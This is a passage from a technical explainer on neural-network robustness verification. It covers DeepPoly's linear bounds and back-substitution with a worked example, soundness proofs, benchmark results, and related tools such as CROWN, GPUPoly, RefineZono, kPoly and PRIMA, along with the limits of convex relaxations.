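Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped curves that bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the whole input range is positive, the straight line joining the curve's two ends lies below the curve, and DeepPoly uses it as the lower bound. If the whole range is negative, that line lies above the curve, and DeepPoly uses it as the upper bound. DeepPoly draws any other bound as DeepZ does, through the left end of the curve for a lower bound or the right end for an upper bound, with the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends.

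For max-pooling, if one input is certain to be the largest, the output equals that input. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the input with the highest lower bound $l$ as the output's linear lower bound, and the highest upper bound $u$ of any input as its constant upper bound. The upper bound is quite crude because it no longer depends on any neuron.

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) points out that the rest of the method works for any nonlinear function once someone has found linear bounds for it. The paper finds such bounds for the product of a sigmoid and a tanh, an operation in recurrent networks.

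### Back-substitution

The easy way to get $l_i$ and $u_i$ for an affine neuron is to insert the ranges of the neurons in its formula, but that brings back the imprecision of intervals. DeepPoly inserts linear bounds instead and works backwards through the network. For an upper bound, it does the following:

1. Start with the neuron's own formula.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its upper linear bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its lower linear bound.
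3. Collect the terms, so that several occurrences of the same earlier neuron add up or cancel.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs are left, then insert the extreme value of each input.

A lower bound needs the opposite choices in step 2. If the current expression is $v + \sum_j w_j x_j$, the next one is

$$v + \sum_j \Big(\max(0, w_j)\, a_j^{\le}(x) + \min(w_j, 0)\, a_j^{\ge}(x)\Big).$$

The relations between neurons become useful in step 3, because DeepPoly combines all the terms that depend on the same input before it inserts any numbers.

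For each neuron that DeepPoly bounds, going back through one layer of $N$ neurons takes up to $N^2$ multiplications, so bounding a single neuron in a network of $L$ layers takes about $L N^2$. For all $LN$ neurons, the total is on the order of $L^2 N^3$. Doubling the width of every layer multiplies the number of operations by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four. Interval analysis needs only about $L N^2$ operations for the whole network.

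The neurons of a layer don't depend on each other, so a computer can process them in parallel. Singh and colleagues also mention that the analyzer can trade precision for speed by stopping the substitution at an intermediate layer and inserting that layer's ranges, or by substituting all the way back for only some of the neurons.

### The small network, step by step

The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, so $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_4 = x_1 - x_2$ both lie in $[-2, 2]$. Their ReLUs are unstable. Both candidate areas equal $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 4 = 4$, so DeepPoly picks slope 0:

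$$0 \le x_5 \le 0.5x_3 + 1, \qquad 0 \le x_6 \le 0.5x_4 + 1.$$

Both outputs get the range $[0, 2]$. The next neuron is $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$. Both coefficients are positive, so its upper bound uses both upper lines:

$$x_7 \le 0.5x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The two occurrences of $x_2$ cancel. The lower bound is $0 + 0 = 0$, which gives $x_7$ the range $[0, 3]$. In $x_8 = x_5 - x_6$ the second coefficient is negative, so the two bounds mix upper and lower lines:

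$$x_8 \le (0.5x_3 + 1) - 0 = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \le 2,$$
$$x_8 \ge 0 - (0.5x_4 + 1) = -0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 1 \ge -2.$$

Since $x_7$ can't be negative, its ReLU is stable and DeepPoly sets $x_9 = x_7$ exactly. In DeepZ this neuron was unstable, because the lower bound for $x_7$ was $-1$. The other ReLU is unstable and its input $x_8$ has the same range as before, so $0 \le x_{10} \le 0.5x_8 + 1$, which gives $x_{10}$ the range $[0, 2]$.

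The first output is $x_{11} = x_9 + x_{10} + 1$. Its upper bound takes four substitutions, one for each layer of affine or ReLU neurons on the way back:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_{11} &\le x_7 + (0.5x_8 + 1) + 1 = x_7 + 0.5x_8 + 2\\
&= (x_5 + x_6) + 0.5(x_5 - x_6) + 2 = 1.5x_5 + 0.5x_6 + 2\\
&\le 1.5(0.5x_3 + 1) + 0.5(0.5x_4 + 1) + 2 = 0.75x_3 + 0.25x_4 + 4\\
&= x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 4 \;\le\; 5.5.
\end{aligned}$$

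Its lower bound is $x_7 + 0 + 1 = x_5 + x_6 + 1 \ge 1$. For the second output, $x_{12} = x_{10}$, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is

$$x_{12} \le 0.5x_8 + 1 = 0.5x_5 - 0.5x_6 + 1 \le 0.25x_3 + 1.5 = 0.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 1.5 \le 2.$$

The ranges $[1, 5.5]$ and $[0, 2]$ overlap, so comparing them proves nothing. DeepPoly therefore adds one more affine neuron, $x_{13} = x_{11} - x_{12}$, and bounds it like any other:

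$$x_{13} = (x_9 + x_{10} + 1) - x_{10} = x_9 + 1 = x_7 + 1 = x_5 + x_6 + 1 \;\ge\; 1.$$

In $x_{11} - x_{12}$, the term $x_{10}$ cancels before DeepPoly has to replace it by a bound. DeepPoly finds that the difference is at least 1 for every input, which proves the property. This is the true minimum, since the network reaches it whenever $x_5$ and $x_6$ are both zero. The upper bound on the difference is $(x_1 + 2) + 1 \le 4$.

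| Neuron | Intervals | DeepZ | DeepPoly | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_7$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[-1, 3]$ | $[0, 3]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_{10}$, $x_{12}$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[-1, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_{11}$ | $[1, 7]$ | $[-0.25, 5.5]$ | $[1, 5.5]$ | $[1, 5]$ |
| $x_{11} - x_{12}$ | $[-1, 7]$ | $[0.25, 4]$ | $[1, 4]$ | $[1, 3]$ |

### Why the bounds are sound

Singh and colleagues prove that each of DeepPoly's transformers is sound in the sense defined earlier, $f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(f^\#(a))$, and that the affine transformer is exact. The analysis of a whole network is therefore also sound, by the layer-by-layer argument.

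The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every transformer preserves:

$$\gamma(a) \subseteq [l_1, u_1] \times \dots \times [l_n, u_n].$$

In words, any point that the linear bounds allow also lies within the stored numbers. The ReLU transformer depends on this. Its two lines satisfy

$$\lambda x \;\le\; \max(0, x) \;\le\; \frac{u(x - l)}{u - l}$$

only for $x$ between $l$ and $u$. Beyond either end, the upper line drops below the ReLU's graph. The invariant guarantees that no point of $\gamma(a)$ has an $x$ outside that range.

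It also explains why DeepPoly stores the negative number $l$ as the lower bound when the lower line has slope 1. The actual output is never negative, so 0 would also be a valid lower bound. But the linear bound $y \ge x$ allows $y$ to go as low as $l$, so if DeepPoly stored 0, $\gamma(a)$ would contain points outside the stored range.

For an affine neuron, induction on the steps of back-substitution proves that DeepPoly preserves the invariant. The first expression equals the neuron's value. No replacement increases the expression, so every later expression is at most the neuron's value. The last expression is a number, which DeepPoly stores as $l_i$. The proof for $u_i$ is the same with the inequalities reversed.

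All this assumes exact real arithmetic. To cover rounding, the implementation replaces each coefficient by a small interval.

### The 2019 experiments

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR10, excluding those the network already misclassified. The perturbation was the standard box of radius $\epsilon$. The fully connected networks had between 610 and 7,178 hidden neurons, and the convolutional networks had up to 88,500.

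On fully connected networks DeepPoly was clearly better:

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Activation | $\epsilon$ | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,810 | ReLU | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST | 4,106 | ReLU | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST | 3,010 | sigmoid | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST | 3,010 | tanh | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR10 | 610 | ReLU | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR10 | 1,810 | ReLU | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
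| CIFAR10 | 7,178 | ReLU | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

DeepPoly was also up to 4 times faster on the MNIST networks and up to 7 times faster on the CIFAR10 networks. On the two MNIST networks where Singh and colleagues counted unstable neurons, DeepPoly left fewer of them than DeepZ. This improves precision further, because every stable neuron gets an exact transformer.

The sigmoid and tanh rows are odd given the 2018 experiments, in which DeepZ proved 74% at $\epsilon = 0.03$ on sigmoid and tanh networks of about this size, also trained on adversarial examples. Perhaps the 2019 networks had different weights. In any case, only results from the same paper can be safely compared here.

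On large convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, the advantage mostly disappears:

| Dataset | Network | $\epsilon$ | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
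| CIFAR10 | ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR10 | ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly was three to ten times slower than DeepZ here, because each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer, and DeepZ's implementation made better use of that. DeepPoly's gain in precision was mainly at larger perturbations. On a small convolutional MNIST network trained with DiffAI, DeepZ proved slightly more for $\epsilon$ up to 0.1, but at 0.12 DeepPoly proved 70% and DeepZ 53%.

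Singh and colleagues also proved a property about rotation, which they believe was the first of its kind. They proved it for one MNIST image of a 3 and the fully connected network with 610 hidden neurons. The property covers any change of up to 0.001 in each pixel, followed by any rotation between $-45$ and $65$ degrees. When software rotates an image, each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, so the possible results form an infinite set that a box approximates poorly.

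They cut the 110 degrees into 220 pieces of half a degree. For each piece, they ran an interval analysis of the rotation program to get a box containing all the rotated images, then ran DeepPoly on that box. Half a degree was too coarse for the interval analysis, so they cut each piece into 300 smaller ones and took the smallest box around the 300 results. Computing the boxes took about 2.5 minutes, and analysing the network took about 5.5 minutes. The proof failed without the 300-fold subdivision. It also failed with a single box for the full range of angles, even when they computed that box from 10,000 subdivisions. The proof covers only one image on a very small network, but the method of splitting the inputs and analysing each part is general.

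### Why neither domain is always tighter

Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors on their benchmarks. Their results include exceptions, such as ConvBig, where a competitor reached 79% and DeepPoly 78%.

The reason is easiest to see on fully connected ReLU networks. There, as they note, DeepZ has the same precision as Fast-Lin, a tool that uses linear bounds. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) shows that Fast-Lin is the special case of a DeepPoly-like analysis in which the lower line has the same slope as the upper one, $u/(u-l)$. So on these networks DeepZ and DeepPoly differ only in the slope of the lower line, and the best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron.

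If $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ in $[-2, 2]$, DeepZ uses $0.5x$ as the lower bound on $y$, and DeepPoly uses $0$. For $y$ itself, DeepPoly gives the correct minimum of $0$, while DeepZ gives $-1$. But if the next layer computes $y - 0.5x$, whose true range is $[0, 1]$, DeepZ gives the correct minimum of $0.5x - 0.5x = 0$, while DeepPoly gives $0 - 0.5x$, which can be as low as $-1$. DeepPoly chooses its bound by minimizing the area of the relaxation for each neuron separately, so the choice doesn't depend on the $-0.5x$ in the next layer.

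All the reported cases in which DeepZ proved more than DeepPoly come from networks trained with DiffAI, which itself uses zonotopes. This training may have tuned the networks to DeepZ's kind of approximation, though nobody seems to have tested that explanation on these networks. Since both analyses are sound, a verifier can run both and accept a proof from either.

Sometimes DeepPoly and DeepZ both fail. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example network with outputs $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 2.5)$, for inputs in $[-1, 1]$. The true minimum of $y_2 - y_1$ is 0.5, but DeepPoly's lower bound is $-0.5$. Only the ReLU for $y_1$ is unstable. Since $y_1$ is subtracted, only its upper line affects the bound, and no choice of lower slope would help. DeepZ uses the same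 upper line, so it also gets $-0.5$.

### CROWN

CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, appeared two months before DeepPoly and is nearly the same analysis described in different terms. Like DeepPoly, it bounds each activation by two lines, chooses between them according to the sign of the coefficient, and works back through the network to its inputs. Its computational complexity is of the same order, $L^2 N^3$. The verifier α,β-CROWN later built on these bounds.

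Zhang and colleagues ask a slightly different question, namely how large $\epsilon$ can get before the proof fails. They find the answer by binary search. They also allow perturbations other than boxes. If back-substitution has produced the lower bound $w \cdot x + c$, then its minimum over all $x$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x_0$ in the $p$-norm is

$$w \cdot x_0 - \epsilon\,\|w\|_q + c, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

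For a box, $\|w\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

CROWN chooses the ReLU's lower slope by area, as DeepPoly does. Compared with Fast-Lin's fixed slope, this raised the average $\epsilon$ by 19% to 26% on two large fully connected networks. On the CIFAR10 network, which has seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the average $\epsilon$ for box perturbations rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and the time rose from 9 to 17 seconds. These figures come from 100 images, each tested against one randomly chosen rival label, which is easier than ruling out every rival.

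The developers of GPUPoly, including three of DeepPoly's, say that the full version of CROWN has the same precision as DeepPoly. That is true up to details, and a detail can decide a proof. When $u = -l$ the two areas are equal, and CROWN picks slope 1 where DeepPoly picks 0. In the small network, this happens at both of the first ReLUs. With slope 1, the lower bounds become $x_5 \ge x_3$ and $x_6 \ge x_4$, so $x_7$ can go down to $x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1 \ge -2$. Its range is now $[-2, 3]$, its ReLU is unstable, and the area rule again gives slope 1. The margin's lower bound comes out as

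$$x_9 + 1 \ge x_7 + 1 \ge x_3 + x_4 + 1 = 2x_1 + 1 \ge -1,$$

and the proof fails. DeepPoly's success on its own example depends on how it breaks a tie. Real weights rarely produce exact ties, but near-ties are just as arbitrary, because a tiny change in $l$ or $u$ can flip the slope from 0 to 1.

### GPUPoly

Back-substitution for a whole layer is a chain of matrix products. The matrix $M^k$ holds the coefficients of all the expressions, with one row for each neuron under analysis and one column for each neuron of layer $k$. If $F^k$ holds the weights of affine layer $k$, going back one layer means computing $M^{k-1} = M^k F^k$. Graphics processors compute such products very quickly, and Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) used them for GPUPoly, the verifier described in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. Much of GPUPoly's speed comes from two further ideas.

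GPUPoly skips coefficients that are zero. In a convolutional network, an expression at any stage involves only a small patch of neurons. If the patch has width $W$, and the layer has filters of width $f$ that move $s$ positions at a time, the patch one layer further back has width $(W - 1)s + f$. GPUPoly computes the patches in advance and multiplies only their small dense matrices.

The other is to stop early. GPUPoly first runs a fast interval analysis. If this shows that a ReLU is stable, GPUPoly skips back-substitution for that neuron, because its transformer is exact and tighter bounds on its input would not improve it. Serre, Müller and colleagues, in a poster also titled *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, describe the two analyses as complementary because intervals are exact on ReLUs and approximate on affine layers, while DeepPoly is the reverse.

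The results have the same precision as DeepPoly's. On a DiffAI-trained convolutional CIFAR10 network with about 230,000 neurons, the median time per image fell from 309 seconds on a CPU to 4.54 milliseconds on a GPU, a factor of 68,000. For normally trained networks, Müller and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 250 times, but their median times imply factors between about 900 and 1,900.

These times depend heavily on how the network was trained. A network trained for provable robustness has few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly can nearly always stop early. Verifying an 18-layer residual network took 16.9 milliseconds per image when it was trained with DiffAI and 397 seconds when it was trained on adversarial examples, even though the perturbation was much smaller in the second case. The headline figure, 34.5 milliseconds for a 34-layer network with almost a million neurons, is also for a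 network trained with DiffAI. That network classified only 356 of 1,000 test images correctly, and GPUPoly proved 229 of those robust at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, a faster variant of CROWN that uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only at the end. On a normally trained MNIST network with 3,010 neurons, GPUPoly proved 7,291 of 9,844 properties and CROWN-IBP proved none. CROWN-IBP took 130 microseconds per image, about a seventieth of GPUPoly's time. So the slow part of DeepPoly, substituting back from every hidden layer, seems to be what makes it useful on networks not trained for verification.

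### Generating and speeding up such analyses

Until recently, trying a new variant of DeepPoly meant writing a lot of low-level matrix code. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents Neuton, which generates that code from a description of what happens at a single neuron. The description of DeepPoly takes about 20 lines. One of the new variants tested, SkipPoly, matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 test networks and was at least as fast on half of them.

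*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* uses a language model to write abstract transformers. A symbolic checker tests each proposal for soundness. If a proposal fails, the model gets counterexamples and a score for how far off it was, then tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. For common nonlinear functions, the generated transformers were about as good as those written by experts. Because the checker rejects unsound transformers, the model's mistakes waste time but don't lead to false proofs.

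Scepter, the 2026 system by Singh and colleagues, speeds up the analyses that Neuton generates. The pattern of zeros in the coefficient matrices depends on the network's architecture, not on its weights or the input set, so Scepter works out the pattern once for each architecture and generates code that it can reuse for every image and property. In exact arithmetic, the bounds are provably unchanged.

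On a graphics card, Scepter runs DeepPoly 6.57 times faster than GPUPoly on average. It also completes the analysis on networks with 2.9 million and 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any other DeepPoly implementation in the comparison could analyse had about 968,000 neurons.

More speed can also lead to more proofs, because DeepPoly's bounds get tighter as the input set shrinks. For each of 80 stability properties of a network that controls a quadrotor, Singh and colleagues let the verifier split the input set into smaller and smaller boxes for up to 25 seconds. It proved all 80 when Scepter computed the bounds, at a median of 6.27 million boxes per second, but solved only 12 with auto_LiRPA, another fast implementation of the same bounds.

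## What the approximations lose, and what ERAN does to recover it

In the small network, DeepPoly's upper bound for $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$ is 3, although the true maximum is 2. This did not affect the result, because the margin depended only on the lower bound. If the property had been $x_7 \le 2.5$, DeepPoly would have failed to prove it, even though it is true.

### Where the extra 1 comes from

DeepPoly drops one of the two lower sides of the triangle around each unstable ReLU, so that is the obvious suspect. But putting the side back doesn't help. The full triangles are

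$$x_5 \ge 0,\quad x_5 \ge x_3,\quad x_5 \le 0.5x_3 + 1, \qquad x_6 \ge 0,\quad x_6 \ge x_4,\quad x_6 \le 0.5x_4 + 1.$$

At the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 1. The triangles then allow $x_5 = x_6 = 1.5$, which makes the sum 3. The network gives $x_5 = x_6 = 1$.

Each triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of its ReLU over $[-2, 2]$, so nobody can find a tighter convex shape that relates $x_5$ to $x_3$ alone. The missing information is about $x_3$ and $x_4$ together. They always lie in the diamond $|x_3| + |x_4| \le 2$, while the triangles use only their separate ranges, which allow the whole square. Since $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x = |x|$, the diamond gives

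$$2x_5 + 2x_6 - x_3 - x_4 = |x_3| + |x_4| \le 2.$$

Since $x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1$, the inequality $2(x_5 + x_6) \le x_3 + x_4 + 2$ gives $x_5 + x_6 \le 1 + x_1 \le 2$, which is exact. Adding the upper sides of the two triangles gives the same inequality with the constant 4 instead of 2, because $|x_3| + |x_4|$ can reach 4 in the square.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues derive this joint constraint for the same two neurons in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019). They use it to bound $x_5 + 2x_6$. The triangles give an upper bound of 5, while the joint constraint gives the true maximum, 4.

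There is also a way to get 2 while still handling one ReLU at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the affine step before it, so the bounds refer to all the inputs of that step instead of just its result. In the small network this allows

$$x_5 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \le 1 + x_2, \qquad x_6 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2,$$

and the sum is again at most 2. The triangle's upper side for $x_5$ is only the average of two such bounds, $1 + x_1$ and $1 + x_2$.

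### The convex barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines how much an analyzer could gain by using the best shape for each activation separately. Its framework covers every method that encloses each activation function between a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound, using only the range of the function's input. These methods include DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN and Fast-Lin. For ReLU, the tightest such enclosure is the triangle. Some other verifiers work on the dual of the optimisation problem, a second problem whose solutions also give valid bounds. The paper proves that for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, these dual methods cannot give tighter bounds than the tightest method in the framework.

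"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" measures this limit by computing the best bounds possible when each ReLU is approximated by a triangle. This takes two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, and then one more for each rival label. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The paper compares the results with a fast method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that belongs to the same framework, with an adversarial attack, and with an exact solver limited to an hour per image.

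The table shows the *robust error* on MNIST, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or could misclassify after a change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel. A verifier can only give an upper bound on this error, which is the share of images it can't prove safe. All four rows are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Robust error, from the exact solver | Upper bound, best triangles | Upper bound, fast method |
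|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, the exact solver shows that at most 13.48% of the images are unsafe, while the triangles leave 26.41% unproved. So at least 12.9% of the test images are safe, but no method in the framework can prove it. Switching from the fast method to the best triangles narrows the gap to the exact solver, but most of the gap remains on the first three networks.

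A second experiment measured the largest $\epsilon$ that each method could prove safe for ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the smallest perturbation the attack needed was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest one proved safe using the triangles. On CIFAR10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2. Part of this gap may exist because the attack can miss closer counterexamples. The results in the table don't have this problem because they come from an exact solver.

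The result rules out progress through better lines or curves around single activations. It doesn't apply to joint constraints like the one for $x_5$ and $x_6$, splitting into cases, or semidefinite relaxations, which use a different kind of convex optimisation. The last row shows that the barrier matters much less for networks trained to be easy to verify.

### RefineZono and RefinePoly: tighter ranges from a solver

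RefineZono was ERAN's first answer. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, combine DeepZ with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which some variables may take only whole-number values. With a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1, linear constraints can describe an unstable ReLU $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ exactly:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1 - a).$$

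If $a = 0$, the constraints force $y = 0$ and $x \le 0$. If $a = 1$, they force $y = x \ge 0$. Now suppose that $a$ may be any number between 0 and 1. Eliminating it from the last two constraints gives

$$y \le \frac{u(x - l)}{u - l},$$

which is the upper side of the triangle. So the ordinary linear program (LP) is stuck at the convex barrier, and the exact version gets past it by requiring whole numbers. This requirement is also what makes the solver slow, since it may have to try both values for many neurons.

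The constraints contain the neuron's bounds $l$ and $u$, and the solver works faster if these are tight. Abstract interpretation can supply tight bounds, so it is useful even for exact verification. On a small MNIST network with about 160 neurons, each exact method that Singh and colleagues tested proved 85% of the images robust. The average time was 28 seconds with bounds from DeepZ, 35 seconds with bounds from linear programs, and 123 seconds with bounds from intervals.

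For larger networks, RefineZono proceeds layer by layer:

1. It runs DeepZ through the next affine layer, which gives a range for every neuron.
2. It picks out neurons whose ranges are wide and whose outgoing weights are large, because errors there matter most.
3. For these neurons, it has the solver minimise and maximise the neuron's value, subject to constraints that describe the network so far. It uses MILP in early layers and the cheaper LP in later ones.
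4. It applies DeepZ's ReLU rule with the new ranges. A tighter range means a smaller parallelogram, and some neurons turn out to be stable.

The solver works under a time limit, often one second per neuron. If it runs out of time, it still returns valid bounds, just looser ones.

In the small network, the solver would reduce the range of $x_7$ from DeepZ's $[-1, 3]$ to the true $[0, 2]$, making the next ReLU stable. As in the earlier DeepZ example, this weakens the lower bound on the margin from 0.25 to 0. Tighter ranges usually help, but they don't guarantee a tighter final zonotope. RefineZono can recover the lost precision here by also giving the solver the final comparison, since an exact encoding of the whole network yields the margin's true minimum of 1.

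Singh and colleagues compared RefineZono with DeepPoly on ten networks, using the first 100 test images for each. RefineZono proved more images robust on six networks and the same number on four. The gain was largest on the MNIST network 6×100, where the share of images proved robust rose from 47% with DeepPoly to 67% with RefineZono. On 9×200, it rose from 30% to 38%. But DeepPoly took less than a second per image on these two networks, while RefineZono took more than three minutes on 6×100 and almost fourteen minutes on 9×200.

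RefinePoly does the same kind of refinement starting from DeepPoly, and adds the joint constraints described next. ETH Zurich warns that the results of both refined analyses depend on processor speed because of the time limits. ERAN may prove a property on one computer but report "Failed" for it on a slower one.

### kPoly and PRIMA: several neurons at once

kPoly, by Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, automates the step from the two triangles to the joint constraint. It divides the unstable neurons of a layer into groups of $k$. For each group it does the following:

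1. It uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of the group's inputs with coefficients $-1$, 0 or 1. This gives $3^k - 1$ constraints, which is 8 for a pair and 26 for a group of three. For $x_3$ and $x_4$, these constraints describe the diamond.
2. It splits the resulting shape into $2^k$ parts, one for each combination of signs. Every ReLU in the group is linear on each part.
3. It computes the convex hull of all the parts, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them, in the $2k$-dimensional space of the group's inputs and outputs.

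kPoly then adds the constraints that describe this hull to a linear program for the network.

The tightest convex approximation of a layer would put all its neurons into one group. With 200 unstable neurons, that would require computing the convex hull of $2^{200}$ parts, so kPoly computes exact hulls only for groups of two or three. For groups of five, it combines the constraints from all ten subsets of three.

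Approximating neurons together, even in small groups, tightens the bounds considerably. Singh and colleagues computed a box around the ten outputs of the 9×200 network for $\epsilon = 0.015$. Its volume was $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ when neurons were approximated one at a time, $5.1 \times 10^7$ in pairs and $3.0 \times 10^5$ in groups of three. The total reduction, a factor of about $10^9$, is equivalent to making each of the box's ten sides about 8 times shorter.

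The exact convex hull limits kPoly because computing it takes several minutes for a single group of four neurons. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, replaced it with an approximate hull that still contains every possible point. PRIMA splits a group's input shape along one neuron at a time, then joins the pieces in pairs, adding one output variable at each step. This keeps most of the work in low dimensions, where the approximation loses little or nothing. A group of four now takes less than 50 milliseconds. The researchers found it best to use this speed to handle many overlapping groups of three rather than larger groups.

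The table shows results for the first 1,000 test images. Most of the results come from the kPoly and PRIMA papers, and a few come from ERAN's project page. The last column is an upper bound on how many images any sound verifier could prove.

| Dataset | Network | $\epsilon$ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | PRIMA | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6×100 | 0.026 | 160 | 312 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
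| MNIST | 9×100 | 0.026 | 182 | 304 | 369 | 428 | 820 |
| MNIST | 6×200 | 0.015 | 292 | 341 | 574 | 690 | 901 |
| MNIST | 9×200 | 0.015 | 259 | 316 | 506 | 624 | 911 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 0.12 | 158 | 179 | 347 | 598 | 746 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.3 | 711 | 648 | 736 | 775 | 804 |
| CIFAR10 | ConvSmall | 2/255 | 359 | 347 | 399 | 446 | 482 |
| CIFAR10 | ConvBig | 2/255 | 421 | 305 | 459 | 483 | 613 |
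| CIFAR10 | ResNet | 8/255 | 243 | 243 | 245 | 249 | 253 |

On the first five networks, which were trained normally, PRIMA closes 39% to 75% of the gap between DeepPoly and the upper bound. DeepPoly already proves most of what is possible on the other four, which were trained to be robust.

Joint constraints account for only part of the improvement, because kPoly and PRIMA also use linear programs and, on some networks, encode part of the network exactly. A smaller experiment, on the first 100 images for the MNIST ConvSmall network, separates these effects better. kPoly proved 20 images using only triangles and 35 using groups of neurons, so most of the gain there comes from treating neurons together. Random groups proved 34, so how kPoly chooses the groups hardly matters.

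PRIMA takes between 11 seconds and about 7 minutes per image on these networks. It is mostly faster than kPoly, but hundreds of times slower than DeepPoly on the fully connected networks. The bottleneck is now the linear solver, which runs on a CPU. β-CROWN, which splits unstable neurons into cases on a GPU, proved slightly more images than PRIMA on the two CIFAR10 convolutional networks in the table. On another CIFAR10 network, CNN-A-Mix, β-CROWN proved 43 of 100 images. PRIMA proved 57 of the same images according to its preprint, but only 50 according to ERAN's project page, so its lead may be smaller than the preprint suggests.

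PRIMA also works for sigmoid and tanh, which kPoly can't handle. On a tanh network with nine layers of 100 neurons, it verified 52 of 98 images where DeepPoly verified 18, though the time per image rose from 0.4 to 183 seconds. Müller and colleagues also applied PRIMA to a steering network for self-driving cars with about 107,000 neurons. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255, GPUPoly bounded the predicted steering angle within a range 19.63 degrees wide on average, which PRIMA narrowed to 16.54 degrees.

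### What no convex relaxation can do

Some of the imprecision might come from the particular network, and another network that computes the same function might be easy to analyse exactly. Several theorems limit how much precision can be gained by switching networks in this way.

Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Their result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. For any robustness radius below half the distance between the points, they construct a set of points that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness.

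*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) extends the question to DeepPoly-like bounds and triangle relaxations of ReLU networks. With a single input, these relaxations can exactly analyse networks for more functions than intervals can. With several inputs, some quite simple functions (convex, monotone and piecewise linear) have no ReLU network that even the triangle relaxation can analyse exactly.

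Joint constraints don't remove the problem either. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove a "universal convex barrier": for general ReLU networks, a relaxation remains incomplete even if it handles any fixed number of neurons and layers together as tightly as a convex set allows.

A tiny network shows why treating a whole layer at once can fail. Its input $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, and it computes

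$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad \text{output} = a - c.$$

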